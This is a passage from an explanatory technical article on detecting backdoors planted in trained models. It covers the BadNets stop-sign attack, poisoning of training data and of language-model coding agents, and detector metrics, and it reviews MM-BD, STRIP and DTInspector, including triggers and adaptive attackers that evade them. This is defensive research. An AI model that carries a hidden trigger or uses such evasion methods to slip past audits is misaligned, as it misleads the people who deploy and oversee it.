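# Detecting planted backdoors in trained models: tests for unusual confidence and audits of training data

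## What a backdoor is and why accuracy tests miss it

A backdoor, which many researchers call a Trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model produce an output an attacker chose whenever a particular feature appears in the input. The feature is called the trigger, and the output is called the target. A trigger might be a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a prompt. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects, so the owner can keep using it without noticing anything wrong.

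Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding or altering examples in a model's training data, which is called poisoning, by editing the numbers inside a finished model, or by changing its architecture. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and ready-made models it builds on. The concern now extends to AI agents that write software. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead such agents to run an attacker's code.

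### The stop-sign experiment

The standard example comes from image classifiers, which are models that assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, developers collect a training set of correctly labelled images and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled images that they held back from training.

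Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked in *BadNets* what could go wrong when a customer pays someone else to train a model. In their scenario, the customer keeps a private test set and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level, so a dishonest contractor has to deliver a model that passes a test the contractor has never seen.

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a small picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. They did not change the network's design. It learned the link between the picture and the label during training, just as it learned every other pattern in the data. They built a separate model for each of three trigger pictures: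 a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The table gives their results in per cent.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary signs, all classes | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The top row shows clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model handles correctly. The bottom row shows the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. The model with the flower backdoor scored slightly better on ordinary signs than the model without a backdoor, and a customer who required 85% accuracy, for example, would have accepted all three. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled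 it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The middle row shows that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by between 4 and 12 points. A customer who broke the results down by class might have wondered why, but would have needed an honestly trained model for comparison to know that accuracy had fallen. Customers who outsource training usually don't have one. A backdoor also doesn't have to cause a noticeable drop in accuracy. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in one corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the honestly trained model's 0.5%, and in some versions it fell. The backdoored models classified more than 99.9% of the triggered digits as the target digit.

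Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers took a backdoored US model and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model would. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one adapted from a model without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6% and the other model scored 70.2%.

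These figures are from 2017, for networks that are tiny by present standards. Attackers who plant backdoors have aimed for the same pattern ever since, with clean accuracy about normal and a high attack success rate.

### Logits, probabilities and confidence

Accuracy depends only on which class comes out on top. Many detectors use the numbers underneath. For each input a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

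p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign receives logits of 5 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning". The probabilities are then about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Here "stop" has a margin of 3, "speed limit" of −3 and "warning" of −4. Only the winning class can have a positive margin. Entropy, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures how widely the probabilities spread, so low entropy means a confident model. It is about 0.4 bits in this example. With three classes, entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to 1.58 bits, when each class has one third.

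Two outputs can have nearly the same probability but very different logit margins. With two classes, a margin of 10 already corresponds to a probability of 99.995%, and tripling the margin to 30 adds less than 0.005 of a percentage point.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Margin and entropy are calculated the same way as before, but at every token. The target of a backdoor in a language model can be a whole passage, such as a block of code with a security hole.

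### What an average leaves out

Test accuracy estimates an average: the chance that the model is right on a random input of the kind that the test set represents. If a share q of such inputs contains the trigger, then

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with the trigger.

The harm from the backdoor appears in the last term, which is weighted by q. An attacker will prefer a trigger that ordinary users rarely or never produce.

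If a trigger occurs naturally once in 100,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one triggered item (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). If one does appear and the model gets it wrong, measured accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy makes about 1,000 ordinary mistakes on the same set, and its score typically varies by about 0.3 points in either direction depending on which test items are sampled, so a drop of 0.01 points would be hard to notice.

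A larger test set helps only a little. With 300,000 items, the chance of including the trigger at least once rises to 95%. But the expected share of triggered items stays at one in 100,000, so on average the backdoor can lower accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. Reducing the sampling error to that size would take about 900 million labelled items, and the tester would still need an otherwise identical model without the backdoor for comparison. The larger set would help someone who read through the errors one at a time and noticed that three out of 30,000 had the same sticker. If the trigger never occurs naturally, q is zero and no amount of ordinary test data can reveal the backdoor.

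None of this limits the harm in use, because the attacker supplies the trigger on purpose.

Evaluators of language models face a similar gap even without an attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. Someone who tried a million prompts before release would most likely never see the failure, but users who sent ten billion would set it off about a hundred times. If inputs are independent and each has probability q of triggering the failure, the chance that m test inputs include no trigger but n later inputs include at least one is (1 − q)^m × [1 − (1 − q)^n], which is 99% with these numbers.

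Testers can sometimes forecast failures that they have not observed. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query, even when that probability is very small. The highest probabilities fall roughly on a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale, and they extend the line to predict the probability for the worst query in a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

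The method needs near misses, however, and a backdoor might not produce any. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method can forecast a model's behaviour on rare inputs from its behaviour on everyday ones unless the everyday behaviour gives some hint of the rare behaviour. Even without a planted fault, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested on real prompts that users or filters had marked as toxic. A backdoor is even harder to forecast because its maker wants the model to show nothing unusual until the trigger appears, and then to switch completely.

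### Why guessing the trigger fails

There are too many possible triggers for a tester to try them all. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can have 2^100 patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, and varying its size, colours or position in the image adds more. A three-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities. Testing them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 4,000 years, and an attacker could use a longer phrase.

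A trigger may work only in certain settings. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers of the TrojAI tests built image models whose triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the entire image, so there was no location to find. During training, the organisers often placed the trigger on other classes too, with the correct labels, so that the model would learn to respond to the pattern only on the intended class. A tester who pasted the right red polygon onto the wrong kind of sign would get a correct answer and miss the backdoor.

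With a language model, the tester also has to recognise when an input has triggered the backdoor. Anyone who knows the right answer can spot a misclassified road sign, but subtly insecure code can pass for an ordinary reply.

### Faults that resemble a backdoor

All classifiers make mistakes, and most mistakes involve no attacker. A model may misread a blurred sign, or its training set may have contained too few examples of some class. With a backdoor, somebody chose the trigger and the target and built the connection between them, but this can be hard to tell from the model's behaviour. Reese and colleagues observe that if a network consistently misclassifies one category, the cause may be a Trojan or simply poor training. Such false alarms were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme, and the organisers tried to reduce them by making the test models as accurate as they could.

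An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. The attacker starts with a finished model, which may have been trained without tampering, and searches for a change that exploits its existing weaknesses. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. Planting a backdoor is easier in one respect, because the attacker chooses the trigger first and can use something as ordinary as a Post-it note. The two can look nearly the same from outside, particularly since a single adversarial pattern sometimes fools a model on many different images. The TrojAI organisers trained their models to resist adversarial examples to make the difference clearer, but some clean models still respond to certain patterns as if somebody had planted them.

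Poisoning is a broader category than backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides poisoning by purpose. Availability poisoning makes a model useless on all inputs, and ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a small number of particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning affects any input that contains the trigger, including inputs that did not exist when the attacker prepared the data. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker tampered with. A rate of 10% was enough for the attack to succeed in Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, and more recent research commonly uses 1% or 5%.

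### How to score a detector

Detectors are either model scans or input checks. A model scan examines a whole model before use and classifies it as backdoored or clean. An input check examines individual inputs or outputs while the model is running. For both, the true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags.

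Suppose a scan flags 90 of 100 backdoored models and 5 of 100 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. If one in every thousand models on a public site has a backdoor, then among a thousand downloads the scan will flag about 50 clean models and usually the backdoored one, so only about one alarm in 56 is correct. Input checks run far more often, so they need even lower false positive rates. At a million requests a day, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms daily.

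Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, the ROC-AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a random backdoored case scores higher than a random clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Because the ROC-AUC covers all thresholds, a detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still miss many backdoors at the low false positive rates its users need.

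A detector's score also depends on what its makers tested it on. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers had evaluated over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. They had tested only about 58% against attackers who knew of the defence and tried to get around it, and most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor.

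### What the defender has to work with

The checks a defender can run depend on what they have. With records of how a model was made, they can carry out a provenance audit, which traces where the data and model files came from, who handled them and what changed along the way, without testing the model's behaviour. Even basic records are often missing or ignored. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made models. Its listings could include a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the downloaded file to check that it hasn't changed. The researchers found 22 listings without one. They also found a well-liked model whose file did not match its published hash, which none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned. They suspected an innocent oversight. A matching hash would have confirmed only that the file was the one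 its publisher had described, and an attacker can publish a correct hash for a backdoored model.

A defender with the training data can search it for poisoned examples, or train in a way that weakens their influence. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for example, assumes a defender who fully controls training but does not know whether the data is poisoned and has no other samples for comparison. According to Vassilev and colleagues, cleaning the data works better when the attacker has tampered with a fairly large part of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

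Many users receive only the finished model, and nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed address this situation. A defender who has the weights can calculate how each output responds to small changes in the input and use this to search for patterns that push one class's score unusually high. The defender can also look for statistical oddities in the weights. A few clean samples make it possible to test a candidate pattern. If pasting it onto known stop signs makes the model classify most of them as speed limits, the pattern is suspicious. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, note that most detectors for finished models assume the defender has such samples. They also note that this defender lacks the training set, any knowledge of the trigger, and a clean model for the same task, which the defender could otherwise use instead. Some methods don't need clean samples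 either. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender relies on the logits that the last part of the network returns when queried directly.

The most restricted defender sees only the model's outputs, and some outputs reveal more than others. In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender gets a probability for every class and knows in general terms what the training data was like, which is enough to train clean and backdoored models for comparison. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the defender has downloaded a language model but can only send it inputs and observe the replies. Anyone who has downloaded a model has its weights, so this assumption best fits a user who lacks the skill or equipment to analyse them. Such a user can still run some input checks. These have one advantage over any scan, because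 the trigger is present in the input during an attack, but they must detect it immediately.

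## MM-BD: scanning a classifier for one class with an abnormally large margin

Someone who downloads an image classifier often gets only the weights. MM-BD (maximum-margin-based backdoor detection) can scan such a model without training data, clean images, or a guess about what the trigger looks like. Wang and colleagues based it on the idea that a backdoor lets the model reach a much larger margin for the target class than for any other class.

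### Finding the largest margin for each class

For each class c, the scan searches for the input on which the model prefers c to every other class by the widest gap:

M(c) = max over x of [ z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x) ]

Here x is any image with pixel values in the permitted range, and z_c(x) is the logit of class c for that image. The expression in brackets is the margin of class c, and M(c) is its maximum margin statistic.

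The search starts from an image of random pixels. At each step, the program uses the model's weights to calculate how the margin would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the margin and resets any pixel that leaves the permitted range. It stops when a step improves the margin by less than one part in 100,000. This procedure, called gradient ascent, finds a peak near its starting point, but a higher one may exist elsewhere. Wang and colleagues therefore ran it from 30 random images per class and kept the largest margin for each class. A ten-class model takes 300 searches, which produce ten margins.

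The image that maximizes the margin doesn't have to contain the trigger. Detectors that reconstruct the trigger, covered in a later section, have to assume how the attacker combined it with the image, for instance by pasting a patch over some pixels or adding a faint pattern to all of them. MM-BD doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the size of the margin.

### Why the target class should stand out

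The features that identify an ordinary class vary from image to image. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, show different species, angles and lighting. A trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. Wang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to this repetition and learns an unusually strong response to the trigger. This response raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of the other classes, which widens the margin.

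The response has to be strong because the trigger competes with real evidence. A stop sign with a sticker on it still looks like a stop sign. Wang and colleagues make this precise for a simple linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose that after training the correct label wins by at least τ on every training image, where the "correct" label of a poisoned image is the target. Let d(x) be the target's logit minus the true class's logit. For a clean stop sign s, d(s) is at most −τ. For the same sign with trigger v added, d(s + v) is at least τ. In a linear model d(s + v) = d(s) + d(v), so the trigger on its own must contribute

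d(v) ≥ 2τ

This is twice the minimum that training guarantees for a clean image. But the argument sets no upper limit on the margins of clean classes, and deep networks aren't linear, so it makes the effect plausible without proving it.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small scale, using networks with three hidden layers. They generated points on a plane in three classes, with 500 training points each, and added either 10 or 100 poisoned points. Both networks classified about 91% of clean test points correctly. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% of the time with 100. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both networks, and it stood out more with 100 poisoned points.

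MM-BD also tests whether a backdoor lowers the logits of the other classes. It compares a clean image classifier with one that has a backdoor whose target is "deer". For each model, it searches for the input that gives "deer" the highest logit, ignoring the other classes. The other logits end up much lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one, even though the search does not try to lower them. A scan that measured only the top logit would miss this part of the evidence.

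Maximising the logit first and calculating the margin afterwards doesn't work well either. In a clean model with 200 classes, the image that maximised the logit for "plunger" also gave a high logit to "drumstick", presumably because the objects look alike. Classes with a lookalike therefore had small margins, which made classes without one look like outliers. Maximising the margin directly avoids most of these false alarms, because the search can avoid features that the two classes share.

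### The outlier test

The scan now has one maximum margin per class and must decide whether the largest is abnormal. It sets the largest aside and fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a longer tail on the right, to the rest. This is the null distribution, the spread of margins that one would expect from classes without a backdoor. The scan then calculates

p = 1 − H(M_max)^(K − 1)

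where K is the number of classes, M_max is the largest margin and H(M_max) is the share of the null distribution that lies below it. The result is the chance that the largest of K − 1 ordinary margins would be at least as big as M_max. If p is below 0.05, the scan reports a backdoor and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

For example, suppose nine of a classifier's ten classes have maximum margins of 34, 36, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 44 and 46, and the tenth has 56. The first nine margins have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4. A Gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has 99.984% of its area below 56, so p = 1 − 0.99984^9, or about 0.0014, and the scan raises an alarm.

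If the tenth class had a margin of 50, the model would pass. A single class would exceed 50 only about 0.94% of the time, but the largest of nine would do so about 8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.08. With these nine margins, the test flags the model once the tenth margin reaches about 51.

In theory, the 0.05 threshold means that 5% of clean models cause a false alarm. The actual rate depends on how well the Gamma curve fits the margins, and nine values are few for estimating its tail. When the model is clean, the largest margin is an ordinary value, so leaving it out makes the fitted curve too narrow and lowers the p-values.

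### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues tested the scan on four sets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes), GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs), and TinyImageNet (200 classes of objects). They used a different network design for each dataset. On each one, they trained 30 backdoored models per attack type and 30 clean models, except on TinyImageNet, where they trained 10 of each. They counted a detection only if the scan also named the correct target class.

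The experiments used five triggers. One was a chessboard pattern that brightened alternate pixels across the whole image by 3 levels out of 255, and another brightened a single pixel by 75 levels. The other three were small patches: random noise, a single colour, and noise blended into the image at 20% strength. Some backdoors worked on images from many classes, and others on images from only one.

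The table gives results in per cent for CIFAR-10 backdoors that worked on every class except the target. Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is a small patch, and PT-RED assumes it is a faint pattern added to the image. ABS looks for individual neurons that can push the model towards one class.

| | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | ABS | PT-RED and ABS together | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 100 | 97 | 67 | 100 | 90 |
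| Single pixel | 37 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise patch | 97 | 13 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Single-colour patch | 77 | 23 | 47 | 57 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 33 | 63 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Clean models flagged | 43 | 23 | 7 | 33 | 13 |

PT-RED worked well on the faint patterns it is designed for and poorly on most patches. Neural Cleanse was less predictable, since it also found the chessboard trigger. MM-BD detected at least 90% of the models backdoored with each trigger. ABS raised fewer false alarms but missed more backdoors. Counting an alarm from either PT-RED or ABS brought detection close to MM-BD's for most triggers but flagged a third of the clean models.

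MM-BD detected fewer of the backdoors that worked on only one class, between 77% and 90% depending on the trigger. On the other datasets, it detected 90% or more for most triggers. The chessboard trigger was again the exception, detected in 73% of the backdoored models on GTSRB and six out of ten in a smaller set of CIFAR-100 results. MM-BD also flagged 10% of clean GTSRB models, but no clean CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet models.

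An MM-BD scan on one graphics card took an average of 27 seconds for CIFAR-10, 37 seconds for GTSRB, just under two minutes for CIFAR-100 and just over eight minutes for TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse took about five minutes for CIFAR-10 and three hours for TinyImageNet.

Wang and colleagues also trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training and limits how much a model can learn from any one example. The margins of all classes shrank, as expected if overfitting produces them, but the scan still detected all five backdoors. The models classified only 58% of clean images correctly, so few people would use them.

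The scan also correctly identified all ten clean and all ten backdoored models in a test on spoken-command classifiers. On three-dimensional point clouds, it found seven of ten backdoors and wrongly flagged two of ten clean models. Text is harder because gradient ascent requires inputs that can change by small amounts, and words don't have intermediate values. Wang and colleagues suggest other search methods for such data.

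After an alarm, the user can replace the model or try to repair it. Wang and colleagues propose repairing it by limiting how strongly each neuron can respond, with the limits set as low as possible without losing accuracy on a few clean images. With 20 clean images per class, this cut the attack success rate of the noise patch on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 1.8%, but the chessboard backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time.

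### Weak triggers and light poisoning

Wang and colleagues say that the maximum margin reveals attacks with a sufficiently high success rate. They illustrate this with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. At four increasing poisoning rates, the attack succeeded 11%, 65%, 88% and 94% of the time, and the scan detected one, six, eight and ten out of ten models. Missing a backdoor that works 11% of the time may be tolerable, but the scan also missed four of the ten models whose backdoors worked 65% of the time, and those are still dangerous.

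Later results show that a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee detection. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) made detection hard on purpose by poisoning as little data as they could while keeping attack success near 90%. Miller and Kesidis also worked on MM-BD. The team trained ten CIFAR-10 models for each attack and scanned each model five times from different random starts.

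The scan still found 82% of the noise patches at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and nearly all the chessboards, single pixels and blended patches at rates of 0.5% to 5%. It found some other triggers less often, as the table shows.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Detected | Detected at 10% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warping of the image | 5% | 84% | 90% | 98% |
| Noise that differs from image to image | 5% | 92% | 76% | 88% |
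| Clean-label | 5% | 89% | 30% | 78% |
| Reduced number of colours | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 66% |

The scan never detected the backdoor in the last row, even though that backdoor almost always worked. Detection improved with heavier poisoning, which fits the explanation that repeating the trigger inflates the margin. A backdoor that needs only a few poisoned images is therefore harder for the scan to detect.

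Detection fell most for backdoors that work on one class. Wang and colleagues detected 87% of the single-class chessboard backdoors when they used 2,000 poisoned images, about 4% of the training set. Yang and colleagues detected 32% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, although the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. Detection fell to zero when they also put the trigger on correctly labelled images from other classes, which taught the model to ignore it there.

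Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and controls the whole training process. This attacker escaped detection, but clean accuracy fell by about three points and the attack needed nearly 11 hours of extra computing. Ordinary training took 35 minutes.

### Few classes and several targets

The outlier test needs enough clean classes to establish what a normal margin is. In a two-class model, setting aside the larger margin leaves only one, which is too few to fit a distribution. With ten classes the test works but raises too many false alarms, as the paper's reviewers also noted. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more backdoors. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell from 11.3% (slightly below the figure in their main results) to zero, and the true positive rate fell from 91.3% to 82.3%.

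The test also assumes that only one class is a target. Suppose that in the invented example one of the nine other classes is a target too, and has a margin of 54 instead of 46. The fitted distribution becomes wider, which raises the p-value for the margin of 56 from 0.0014 to about 0.07, and the model passes the test despite having two backdoors.

In an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for images from some other class, so no clean class remains for comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the outlier test can't work in this case, but margins can still distinguish attacked models from clean ones. They trained ten all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 and compared their margins with those of ten clean models. The area under the ROC curve for false positive rates below 25% was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, which is almost perfect separation. To use this difference, though, a defender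 needs a fixed threshold. Setting one takes clean models, which the scan's intended users don't have, or similar knowledge of what margins are normal for the task.

### Clean classes with large margins

An alarm means that one class has an unusual margin, which can happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images of each class except trucks, and increased the number of truck images. The scan tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. They suspect that uneven class sizes also explain the false alarms on GTSRB, whose larger number of classes should otherwise have made the test more reliable. But imbalance doesn't explain the detections of real backdoors, because the p-value was still 0.00000027 when they poisoned a training set and kept all its classes the same size.

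They also trained a clean model with an extra term that rewarded a large margin for one class. It classified 91.4% of test images correctly and had a p-value of about one in 80 billion. An honest developer would have no reason to train a model this way, but the result shows that even a tiny p-value measures only how unusual the margin is, not the probability that the model is clean.

Some classes have large margins because they are naturally easy to tell apart from all the others. Such a class can cause a false alarm in a clean model or hide the target in a backdoored one, as the second target did in the invented example.

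Yang and colleagues tried to correct for this. The target class gets its margin partly from the trigger and partly from the ordinary features of the class, while a clean class has only ordinary features. Their version of the scan uses ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the network relies on to recognise that class, then adds a penalty when the search activates those features. This removes much of a clean class's margin but leaves the part of the target's margin that comes from the trigger.

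On CIFAR-10 this cut the false positive rate from 14% to 4%. Detection rose from 66% to 96% for single-class noise patches, from 32% to 78% for single-class chessboards, and from zero to 36% for the reduced-colour trigger in the table above. A variant that maximised the logit instead of the margin generally did worse, which supports the original choice of statistic. However, the user now needs clean images. Five per class worked nearly as well as ten, but with only one per class the scan flagged 30% of clean models.

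### Tests by other researchers

Two independent groups have since tested MM-BD on a wider range of networks. Both were presenting rival detectors, so they had an incentive to find that MM-BD performed worse.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested MM-BD on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, covering twelve network designs and ten kinds of attack. MM-BD flagged 38.7% of the backdoored models and 21.4% of the clean ones. Light poisoning can't explain this poor performance, because the poisoning rate was 10% and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. A badly chosen threshold is also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers tuned it separately for each combination of network and dataset. If one in every thousand downloaded models had a backdoor, only about one in 550 models flagged at these rates would actually have one.

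Their own detector, which looks for anomalies in the weights of the final layer, flagged 97.2% of the backdoored models and 1.0% of the clean ones, and took about a millisecond. However, they set it up using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and MM-BD needs no such reference models.

 

*ArcGen* provides the other comparison, reporting ROC-AUC scores that varied widely with the network. For noise and patch triggers of the BadNets type, MM-BD scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10 models using ResNet18, which Wang and colleagues had also used for that dataset, and 0.96 on GTSRB models using the same network. On EfficientNetB0, a more compact network, it scored 0.45 and 0.49, no better than guessing. It also scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on three vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Yang and colleagues had some success with a vision transformer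 they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where the original scan found 42% of the noise patches.

The two independent groups disagree about which networks are difficult for MM-BD. Yu and colleagues tested 32 CIFAR-10 models of each design with patches of various shapes, sizes and positions. MM-BD found 28 of the backdoors in a larger EfficientNet and only 8 in ResNet-18, roughly the reverse of the pattern in *ArcGen*. Yu and colleagues attribute the misses to the variety of patches, which change the margins in different ways, so that one threshold per design doesn't work for all of them. The optimiser used in training may also matter, because it could affect how large the margins grow. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used Adam, while Yu and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent.

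## STRIP, DTInspector and TRODO: watching confidence while inputs are changed

MM-BD starts from random pixels and searches for the largest margin each class can reach. STRIP, DTInspector and TRODO start from actual images, change them, and measure how the model responds. STRIP checks inputs, while DTInspector and TRODO scan models.

### STRIP: blending an input with clean images

If someone lays a half-transparent photograph of a stop sign over a photograph of a speed-limit sign, the result is hard to classify, and a model's confidence usually drops. But a model that has learned to output "speed limit" whenever a trigger such as a yellow square appears will tend to do so whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to check inputs for triggers. The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its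 weights.

For each incoming image x, the check draws N clean images at random and blends each of them with x. It sends the blends to the model, calculates the entropy of each output, and takes the average:

H(x) = (1/N) Σ H_n

H_n is the entropy of the model's output for the n-th blend. The check flags x if H(x) is at or below a threshold.

Suppose the incoming image is a stop sign, the trigger's target is "speed limit" and N is 3. The table shows invented probabilities for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", in that order, and the entropy in bits.

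| Blend | Without trigger | Entropy | With trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 | 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 20%, 70%, 10% | 1.16 | 2%, 97%, 1% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 1.52 | 0.5%, 99%, 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Average | | 1.39 | | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend separately. A model that confidently gave a different answer for every blend would also score near zero, so STRIP would raise a false alarm.

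The defender has no triggered inputs to learn from, so they have to set the threshold using clean ones. They score some clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and pick the value below which, say, 1% of clean inputs should fall. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30, which put the 1% threshold at 0.28.

### How well STRIP worked

Gao and colleagues trained backdoored models on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time. They tested STRIP on each model with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, using 100 blends per image. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For one of the CIFAR-10 triggers, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001.

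Digits were harder for STRIP. The model's confidence stayed fairly high even on blended digits, so scores for clean digits averaged only about 0.2 bits, and STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits that had a small square as the trigger.

The size of the trigger made little difference. STRIP made no errors when a faint cartoon covered the entire image or when ten different triggers led to the same target. It missed 0.1% of images with a patch so transparent that people could barely see it.

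The check takes extra time because the model has to classify every blend. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. A busy service would also need to test more than 2,000 clean images, because even if none of them triggers a false alarm, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.15%.

STRIP's main known failure is on triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger caused images from seven classes to be labelled "horse" 98% of the time, but worked on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Blending a triggered image with a ship can therefore weaken the trigger and make the model's prediction uncertain, as it would be for a clean image. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different spreads of scores, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where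 to set the threshold.

The researchers also tested an attacker who trained the model to give clean and triggered blends similar entropy. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, but clean blends now always scored above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which a defender could notice while setting the threshold. *TED++* (2025), which presents a newer input check, still lists attacks designed to evade perturbation tests as STRIP's weakness.

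### DTInspector: do poisoned images get higher confidence?

DTInspector is for defenders who have both the model and its training data, for example because they trained the model themselves on images from the web. Wang, Yao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MM-BD) introduced it in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (2024). It relies on their observation that a model is usually more confident about poisoned training images than about clean ones. They poisoned CIFAR-10 at increasing rates. Once the attack succeeded 85% of the time, the model's average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean images of the target class. The difference also appeared with five other kinds of attack.

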